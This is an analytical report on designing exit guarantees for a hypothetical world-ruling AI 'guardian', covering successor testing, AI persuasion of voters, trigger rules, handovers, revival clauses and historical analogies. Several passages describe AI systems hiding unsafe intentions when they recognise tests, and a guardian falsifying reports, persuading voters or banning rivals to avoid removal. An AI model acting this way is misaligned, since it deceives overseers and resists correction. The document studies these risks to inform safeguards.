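An AI that deliberately hid its intentions would weaken the evidence far more. Suppose a panel initially gives a proposed successor a 50% chance of being safe. A safe successor passes the panel's test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time, so a pass should raise the panel's confidence to 90%. Now suppose an unsafe successor recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 82% of the time, so a pass should raise the panel's confidence only to 54%.

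Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and lets a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed about as much evaluation awareness in these simulations as in real use. OpenAI warns that a small inconsistency in a simulated tool can still reveal the test, and that a setting realistic enough to fool one generation of models may not work on the next. A panel testing a guardian's successor would have a further problem, because there are no real records of one AI taking over the world's security from another.

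### Swaying a vote

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

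To find strong human opponents for the AI, the researchers ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited about the best 10%. They also hired professional canvassers and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second attempt after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

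| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

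Suppose 55% of voters want the guardian to leave. If it talked to a fifth of those voters shortly before the vote and 48% of that fifth changed sides, support for its departure would drop to just under 50%. This is a rough guide at best. Some of the 48% might have changed their minds anyway, and people probably hold firmer views about who rules the world than about a British policy issue. The participants were also paid volunteers who heard only one side, whereas voters would also hear from the guardian's opponents. But a guardian connected to people's homes, like Goertzel's Nanny, might have no trouble getting their attention.

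AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similar shifts in opinion, and people who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

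A mandate could impose the same limits on a guardian's campaigning. Even under them, a guardian as persuasive as a champion debater could talk to every voter at once. Banning it from campaigning altogether would be simpler, but voters would still need to ask it how many plots it had foiled in the last year, and its answer might decide the vote.

The guardian's opponents could use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls the AI systems may gain power, since they can decide which positions the systems argue for. A guardian whose job includes controlling dangerous AI might have that power. It could ban a system that was campaigning against it and call the ban a safety measure.

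### Combining three triggers

Drafters might hope that nobody could manipulate a date, a safety certificate and a vote at once. Suppose each trigger has a 5% chance of ending the mandate too early and a 20% chance of failing to end it when it should, and that their errors are independent.

If any one trigger is enough to end the mandate, the chance of a premature ending is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, because a single false trigger would cause it. The chance of a missed ending is 0.2³, or 0.8%, because all three triggers would have to miss it. If all three triggers are required, the chance of a premature ending falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but the chance of a missed one rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

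Requiring two of the three is a compromise:

- premature ending: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%
- missed ending: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Both figures are better than those for a single trigger, so this looks like the obvious choice.

However, the date is known in advance. Before it arrives, the mandate can end only with both the certificate and the vote, and the chance of a premature ending is 0.25%. Once it has passed, either one is enough, and the chance rises to 9.75%. A government that wanted to forge an ending would therefore wait for the date and then focus on the weaker of the other two triggers. Drafters could prevent this by always requiring both the certificate and the vote, but the chance of a missed ending would then return to 36%.

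The bigger problem is the assumption that the triggers fail independently. A guardian that controls what people see could make all three fail together. One set of false reports about foiled plots might persuade the panel to withhold its certificate, voters to keep the guardian, and a council to extend the date. If the three triggers always erred together, combining them would achieve nothing, because the chances would be 5% and 20% under every rule.

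Even a modest chance of a common failure makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the guardian can block all three triggers, and otherwise their errors are independent:

| Rule | Missed ending, independent errors | Missed ending, with a 10% chance that the guardian blocks all three |
|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger suffices | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 53.9% |

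Under the first rule, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the guardian's control, so adding a fourth trigger of the same kind would hardly help. A rival could also forge all three triggers at once, but it would have to deceive the guardian as well as everyone else. So combining triggers probably protects people better against a premature ending than against a missed one.

### Separate sources of evidence

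Three panels that all read the guardian's records have only one source of evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same worry about present AI. It criticises Anthropic's assessment of a model partly because most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

Separate sources have to differ at every step, from collecting the data to analysing it. One panel might use only paper records from hospitals that the guardian does not supply. Another might collect its own samples and analyse them on instruments built before the guardian existed. If this cut the chance of a common failure from 10% to 2%, the chance of a missed ending when any one trigger suffices would fall from 10.7% to 2.8%. It is hard to know whether any source would stay out of reach of a guardian with surveillance everywhere.

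Outside assessors also need access, which they usually get from the organisation they are assessing. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but complained that they fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Journalists and legislators can put pressure on a company that breaks such a promise, but they would have much less influence over a guardian that did the same.

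### A delay before the ending

A delay between the trigger and the ending gives people time to discover a fraud. If they have a 10% chance of discovering a forged certificate each month, they have a 72% chance of discovering it during a one-year delay, before the guardian leaves. The delay would also spoil the plan of the government that needs only six months without a guardian.

Delay may help against persuasion too. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI had shifted this group's opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A mandate could therefore require two votes ten months apart to agree before any action, since most of the effect of a single burst of campaigning would have worn off by the second. But the guardian or its opponents could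 campaign again just before that vote, and researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

A delay does not help people waiting for an ending that someone has blocked. It also gives a guardian more time to get the trigger annulled, an extra year if it wants to stay. Drafters could let only proof of fraud cancel an ending during the delay, not a new emergency or a change in the polls. Somebody would then have to judge what counted as proof, and both sides would try to influence that person.

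### Publishing the reasons

A certifier that has to publish its evidence and reasoning is easier to catch in a lie, because outsiders can repeat its calculations and point out omissions. Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how this might work when some of the evidence is confidential. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

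Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and code but withheld most of the conversations, partly because others could use them to train more persuasive AI. A panel that published the weaknesses it had found in each country's hospitals would help anyone planning an attack. If the panel published its tests, governments and AI systems could prepare for them, so it might release each test only after retiring it.

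The published reasons should also be short. People in the persuasion experiments were swayed by the number of claims, and a certificate with a thousand pages of evidence could have the same effect on voters who would never check it. A panel could name the five or six findings that its decision depends on and invite critics to attack those. If the guardian runs the networks where people read the reasons, it could show each reader a different version, so the panel should print some copies and let people compare them in person.

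## What follows the end

An exit guarantee can work as written and still leave people worse off, because it determines only when the guardian's authority ends. What happens next depends on what becomes of the guardian and who takes over its work.

### Five ways to end

Deletion is the most final ending, because the guardian erases every copy of itself and nobody can restart it. People who still knew how to build a guardian could make another, but that might take years.

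A dormant guardian would stop running, and people would keep a copy and an agreed way to revive it. This would make it quicker to bring back in an emergency, but someone could steal the copy.

The guardian could also give up all but a few narrow tasks. Tracking asteroids would be harmless enough, since it takes little more than telescopes. But some narrow-sounding tasks require enormous power. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, for example, can only prevent a second superintelligence by staying stronger than anyone who might build one. A guardian that kept only that job would still be a ruler, because nobody could override its decisions.

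A handover to human institutions ends rule by AI, but a single agency that received all the guardian's robots and its whole surveillance system would be more powerful than any government in history. A handover to another AI usually just changes the ruler, unless the new system gets much less power than the old one.

| Form of ending | Does rule by AI end? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes, until someone builds another guardian | Nobody can do its work |
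| Dormancy | Yes, until someone revives it | Someone revives it for their own purposes |
| Retreat to narrow tasks | Only if people can overrule it | The remaining tasks give it too much power |
| Handover to human institutions | Yes | The institutions fail, or abuse their new powers |
| Handover to another AI | Usually not | The successor is worse |

### The vacuum objection

The vacuum objection to exit guarantees is that the dangers the guardian held back may return if it leaves and nothing equally strong replaces it.

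Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, is optimistic about what could follow a period of protection. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he argues that whoever builds the first very powerful AI should use it to end the immediate danger, then hand the long-term future to some healthy process that allows for moral progress. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, he writes, humanity can take as long as it needs to choose that process. But if only the guardian's presence keeps people safe, they lose that safety when it hands over control.

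A suppressed technology may even be easier to develop after the guardian leaves than before it arrived. Suppose the guardian forbids the training of dangerous AI systems but lets ordinary computers improve, and the price of computing halves every two years. A training run that would have cost $1 billion at the start of the ban would cost about $1 million after 20 years. A commenter on Soares's post expects that people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on a home computer. The guardian could prevent this while it was there, but anyone might be able to do it once the guardian left.

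Governments might also race to build a new guardian. Each might prefer a world without one, but still try to build it for fear that a rival would do so first. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how competition like this can lead to an outcome almost nobody wanted. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, although humanity never chose it.

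A world government could prevent such an outcome by banning whatever gives competitors an unwanted advantage. If it later broke up into rival states, the competition would resume. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

He thinks a strong advantage for defenders could also hold competition back, because it would let a country ignore its rivals. So could cooperation without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. A guardian could spend its last decades helping governments build something similar for dangerous technologies. But a fisher who cheats only takes someone else's fish, whereas a single government that broke a ban on engineered viruses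 could kill billions of people.

### A danger that may never pass

The vacuum objection would matter less if the danger were sure to pass. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

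Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world where people could make them from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments in that world might close every physics department, but someone would still work out the secret or leak it, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal.

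Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every dangerous act. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

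A vulnerability can close, for example if someone invents an affordable defence. But if no defence is possible and nobody forgets how to make the weapon, the world stays vulnerable forever. A guardian whose mandate ends only when the world is safe would then never leave, and one with an end date would leave the world as dangerous as ever. Even if every known vulnerability had closed, someone might invent a technology that opens a new one the year after the guardian left.

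Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves aside most of the arguments against mass surveillance and world government, so his paper is not a case for a permanent guardian.

On his account, the world would need extremely effective policing and global governance, which people could in principle provide themselves. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to an AI system to analyze. If this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. So the guardian could leave even a permanently vulnerable world, but the surveillance would have to continue, and people would govern themselves again without regaining much of their privacy.

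### The successor objection

Goertzel's AI Nanny avoids a power vacuum by handing control to a more intelligent AI. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that this handover conflicts with the Nanny's duty to suppress threatening technologies. A more intelligent AI would itself be a threatening technology, and people would have to research it and build prototypes before it could take over.

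The wording of the Nanny's goals partly avoids the contradiction. The Nanny must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, one of which is to hand over control. A finished successor in year 200 would help it do that. But a working prototype in year 50 could threaten the next 150 years of its work, so the Nanny would have a reason to ban it.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, suggested in the same discussion that the Nanny should probably suppress only unauthorised or unsupervised advances. That would let the research go ahead, but if the Nanny did the supervising, it would control the development of its own replacement. It could reject one prototype after another as unsafe, or approve one that shared its own flaws.

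The Nanny might also be a poor judge of the finished system. When asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This is a fair reply if the Nanny is watching people, but it would be in the chimps' position if it had to assess an AI much more intelligent than itself.

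Drafters could require that the successor be no more intelligent than the guardian and have fewer powers. The guardian would then have a better chance of understanding its successor, but people would have to wait longer for the Singularity that Goertzel wanted the Nanny to prepare for. Drafters could instead require a handover to human institutions, which removes the successor objection but strengthens the vacuum objection.

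### When a guaranteed end is worth the risk

A guardian's departure might lead to a catastrophe, but without it a bad guardian might rule permanently. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers invented for this report, shows how these risks compare.

Let a free future be worth 1, a good permanent guardian 0.8, a bad permanent guardian 0.2 and a catastrophe 0. There is a 10% chance that the guardian is bad. Without an exit guarantee, it stays forever, and the expected value is

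0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now add a guarantee that a good guardian always obeys, and let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe after the guardian leaves. If a bad guardian never leaves, the expected value is

0.9 × (1 − *c*) + 0.1 × 0.2.

This is higher than 0.74 if *c* is below 20%. The guarantee is worthwhile for *c* below 23% if a bad guardian leaves half the time, and for *c* below 26% if a bad guardian always leaves.

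These limits are close together because a bad guardian is unlikely in this example, so the guarantee mostly removes good guardians. If bad guardians never obey, it removes only good ones. The limit is then 20% however likely a bad guardian is, because the guarantee only exchanges a good guardian worth 0.8 for a risky free future.

Different inputs can change the limits a lot:

| Change to the example | Bad guardian never leaves | Leaves half the time | Always leaves |
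|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| The chance of a bad guardian is 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| A good guardian is worth 0.95 | 5% | 9% | 12.5% |
| A good guardian is worth 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| A bad guardian is worth −1 | 20% | 29% | 38% |

Fear of a bad guardian supports an exit guarantee only if a bad guardian might obey it. That depends on why the guardian is bad. If its makers failed to give it the goals they intended, they may have failed with the exit clause too. But a guardian that forbids gene therapy because its drafters wrote a careless ban on engineering viruses may still have a sound exit clause. The guarantee therefore protects better against bad drafting than against a guardian with the wrong goals.

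The value of a free future is also open to dispute. Another commenter on Soares's post worries that future people, if left free, could use their freedom to torture. For someone who thinks a free future is worth no more than life under a good guardian, the guarantee can do good only if some bad guardians would leave.

Finally, *c* covers the whole future, not just the first dangerous years. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, the total risk would reach 20% after about 223 years and 63% after 1,000. To keep the total low forever, people would have to keep reducing the annual risk, which may be impossible if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. However, a catastrophe after 1,000 good years should perhaps count as better than 0, which would make the guarantee more attractive.

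### The European Coal and Steel Community

No human institution has had a guardian's power, but some have had to hand over their work on a fixed date. The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) did so smoothly. France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set it up in 1952 to put their coal and steel industries, both essential for war, under common control. Its treaty had a 50-year term, and governments let it expire on schedule on 23 July 2002, as the European Union's *Expiry of the ECSC Treaty* confirms.

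They had started to prepare about a decade earlier. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, European officials compared several options in the early 1990s and decided to move coal and steel gradually under the treaty of the European Community, which already covered most other industries. In 1997 the national leaders asked the European Commission to plan a research fund financed by income from the ECSC's reserves. A protocol to the 2001 Treaty of Nice then provided for the transfer of the ECSC's assets and debts.

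The Treaty of Nice had not come into force when the ECSC treaty expired on 23 July 2002, so the member states adopted a separate decision. According to the European Parliament's *Expiry of the ECSC treaty*, this decision put the Commission in charge of the money from the next day. The text on Lexaris shows that the decision was temporary and would lapse once the European Community received the assets.

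Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) put the net value of the European Coal and Steel Community's assets at €1.6 billion, which would provide about €60 million a year in interest for research. It also reported that steel companies would have to keep supplying statistics until the end of the year. CORDIS News' *State aid to steel R&D subject to new rules* reported that the Commission proposed to put state aid for steel under the same general rules as aid for other industries.

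The preparations were not perfect. The European Court of Auditors' *Winding-up of the European Coal and Steel Community nearly completed as planned* found that interest rates had fallen so far that the fund no longer earned enough to sustain the research. A guardian's departure might cause much worse problems than a shortage of research money.

The ECSC had a much easier task than a guardian would. The Commission was already running, and nobody was waiting to attack when the treaty lapsed. Nor did the member states take back control of coal and steel, which stayed under European control through another treaty. According to *A requiem for the European coal and steel community (1952-2002)* (Groenendijk and Hospers, 2002), policy on these industries became part of mainstream EU industrial policy.

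### Afghanistan in 2021

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan. For nearly 20 years they protected a new government while trying to build an Afghan army and police force that could replace them. The US spent nearly $90 billion on those forces. In August 2021, as the Americans were leaving, the Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in about ten days.

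Congress created a watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), to oversee the rebuilding effort. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes how American help kept Afghan forces dependent. The US needed victories before it could leave, and its own troops were better at winning them. They often led missions or provided the airstrikes, medical evacuations, supplies and intelligence, so Afghan troops got less practice at fighting alone. The Afghan air force was the army's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but the US did not expect it to be self-sufficient until at least 2030.

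The US also had no reliable way to tell whether Afghan forces were ready. During the troop surge that began in 2009, the Defense Department changed its method of measuring their progress five times. No unit was rated fully independent while the US was transferring responsibility for security, and the highest rating any unit received was "independent with advisors".

In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw all American troops and military contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to it. In April 2021 President Biden announced that the withdrawal would be complete by 11 September. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft began leaving in May. A former US commander quoted by Daily Sabah said this was like pulling all the sticks out of a Jenga tower and expecting it to stand. According to VOA, President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle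 said they realised only after Biden's announcement that their forces could not supply themselves.

People still disagree about whether the US should have left Afghanistan on a fixed date or waited until certain conditions were met. Biden (2021), in *Remarks by President Biden on the Way Forward in Afghanistan*, said the US could not keep extending its presence in the hope of creating ideal conditions for leaving. He was the fourth president to command troops there and did not want to pass the job to a fifth. The Diplomat's *Biden Announces Plan for US Exit From Afghan War* (2021) called the conditions unobtainable and noted that the Trump administration had promised a withdrawal based on conditions, then followed a timetable.

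General Frank McKenzie, then the top American commander in the Middle East, had wanted to keep 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. In UNB's *US troop pullout was key factor in Afghan collapse*, he blames the US agreement with the Taliban because the Afghans learned from it exactly when all assistance would end, and he thinks the worst effect was psychological. But the Taliban had threatened to attack American troops again if they stayed past 1 May 2021, so 2,500 might not have been enough.

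SIGAR's findings support parts of both arguments. In a 2022 interim report, SIGAR called the decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the collapse, because it destroyed morale. The 2023 report still listed that decision first among the immediate causes, but added eight older causes, including a commitment whose length had little to do with how long it takes to build an army. The Defense Department disputed some of the conclusions, and had earlier refused to let SIGAR interview its staff. For its *Final Report* (2025), SIGAR interviewed former senior officials and others, many of whom concluded that the US might never have been able to achieve its goals, whatever strategy it used or however much money it spent.

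If the Afghan army could not work without American help, a later withdrawal date would only have delayed the collapse, and the right conditions for leaving would never have arrived. The European Commission, by contrast, had never depended on the ECSC. Iraq was closer to the Afghan case, since in 1932 it still relied on British aircraft to put down a revolt. A guardian's replacement should therefore have to do the whole job without the guardian's help for some time before the mandate ends.

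### Leaving in stages

A phased withdrawal gives human institutions a chance to fix failures while the guardian can still help. Suppose they have to take over five of its functions, and each handover has an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong. If the guardian hands over all five on the same day and disappears, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails with nobody to help. If it hands over one every two years, it can step back in when something fails, and people can fix the problem before the next stage.

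The Americans had a similar warning in Afghanistan. They ended their main combat mission in December 2014. Earlier that year, General Joseph Dunford had told the Senate that Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate once foreign troops left, and that the only question was how fast. In 2015 the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz, and an Afghan army corps collapsed. The Obama administration sent special forces and air support and delayed the withdrawal. This recovered territory, but Afghan forces still depended on American help. If a stage of a guardian's withdrawal fails, the mandate should require the replacement to pass that stage without help before the withdrawal continues.

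It also matters how the guardian divides up the handover. Afghan soldiers were doing much of the fighting years before the foreign mechanics left, so the earlier stages of the withdrawal did not show what would happen without the mechanics. A guardian could make the same mistake by handing over visible work, such as laboratory inspections, in every region while still maintaining the inspectors' sensors. It would be better to leave one region at a time, ending all its work there, including repairs, supplies and training.

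The guardian should dismantle its most dangerous equipment before its mandate ends, because whoever captured its robots and surveillance systems would have an advantage over others trying to replace it. The US gave Afghan forces more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft, and SIGAR reports that the Taliban now uses some of this equipment.

A guardian that can reverse every stage of its handover can also refuse to carry out the next one. At some point it has to give up the power to come back on its own, and people cannot fully test in advance what will happen after that. Handing over in stages can make this last step smaller by leaving only a few well-understood functions to transfer, but it cannot remove the step.

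### Bringing the guardian back

A revival clause would let people restart a dormant guardian if the danger returned. The League of Nations had no such provision ready for Iraq in 1933. Reviving a guardian would also be much faster than building a new one. Bostrom warns that a newly discovered weapon might leave only hours or days to respond, which could be too late to start building protection.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers a surveillance system that people build in advance and keep "in standby mode". He calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could seize the system and turn it on everyone else. To reduce that risk, he suggests that several independent parties should have to give permission before the system can operate. A dormant guardian might likewise need seven of ten keyholders to revive it. A thief would then have to obtain seven keys,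 but any four keyholders could block a revival that the world badly needed.

The guardian might also be out of date when it wakes. In the discussion of Goertzel's proposal, jimrandomh pointed out that an AI's values can drift even if it never modifies itself, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to understand it. If laboratories changed during a century of dormancy, a guardian instructed to inspect every one might not recognise them.

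Revival could also lead back to permanent rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance each decade of a crisis that makes people revive the guardian, and a 20% chance that any revival becomes permanent. The chance of permanent rule is then 6% per decade, 46% within a century and 71% within two. Frightened people would invite the guardian back without it having to plot its return. They might then keep extending its stay, just as Goertzel was willing to relaunch the Nanny. In the same LessWrong discussion, Richard Kennaway gave a more ordinary example. Britain introduced its present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still has to renew it every year, which it does.

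A revival clause may still be worth having. With the values in the earlier illustration, permanent rule by a good guardian is 0.2 worse than a free future, while a catastrophe is 1 worse. Revival is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than one catastrophe for every five times it leads to permanent rule. If the revived guardian would be bad, revival would have to prevent more than four catastrophes for every five.

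Drafters could reduce the danger by limiting each revival to 90 days and to the powers that the crisis requires. For example, a guardian revived to stop an engineered virus would regain control of laboratories but not of its robots. The mandate could also require the guardian to delete itself after a third revival, so that people could not keep postponing life without it. These limits would face the same enforcement problem as the original exit clause.
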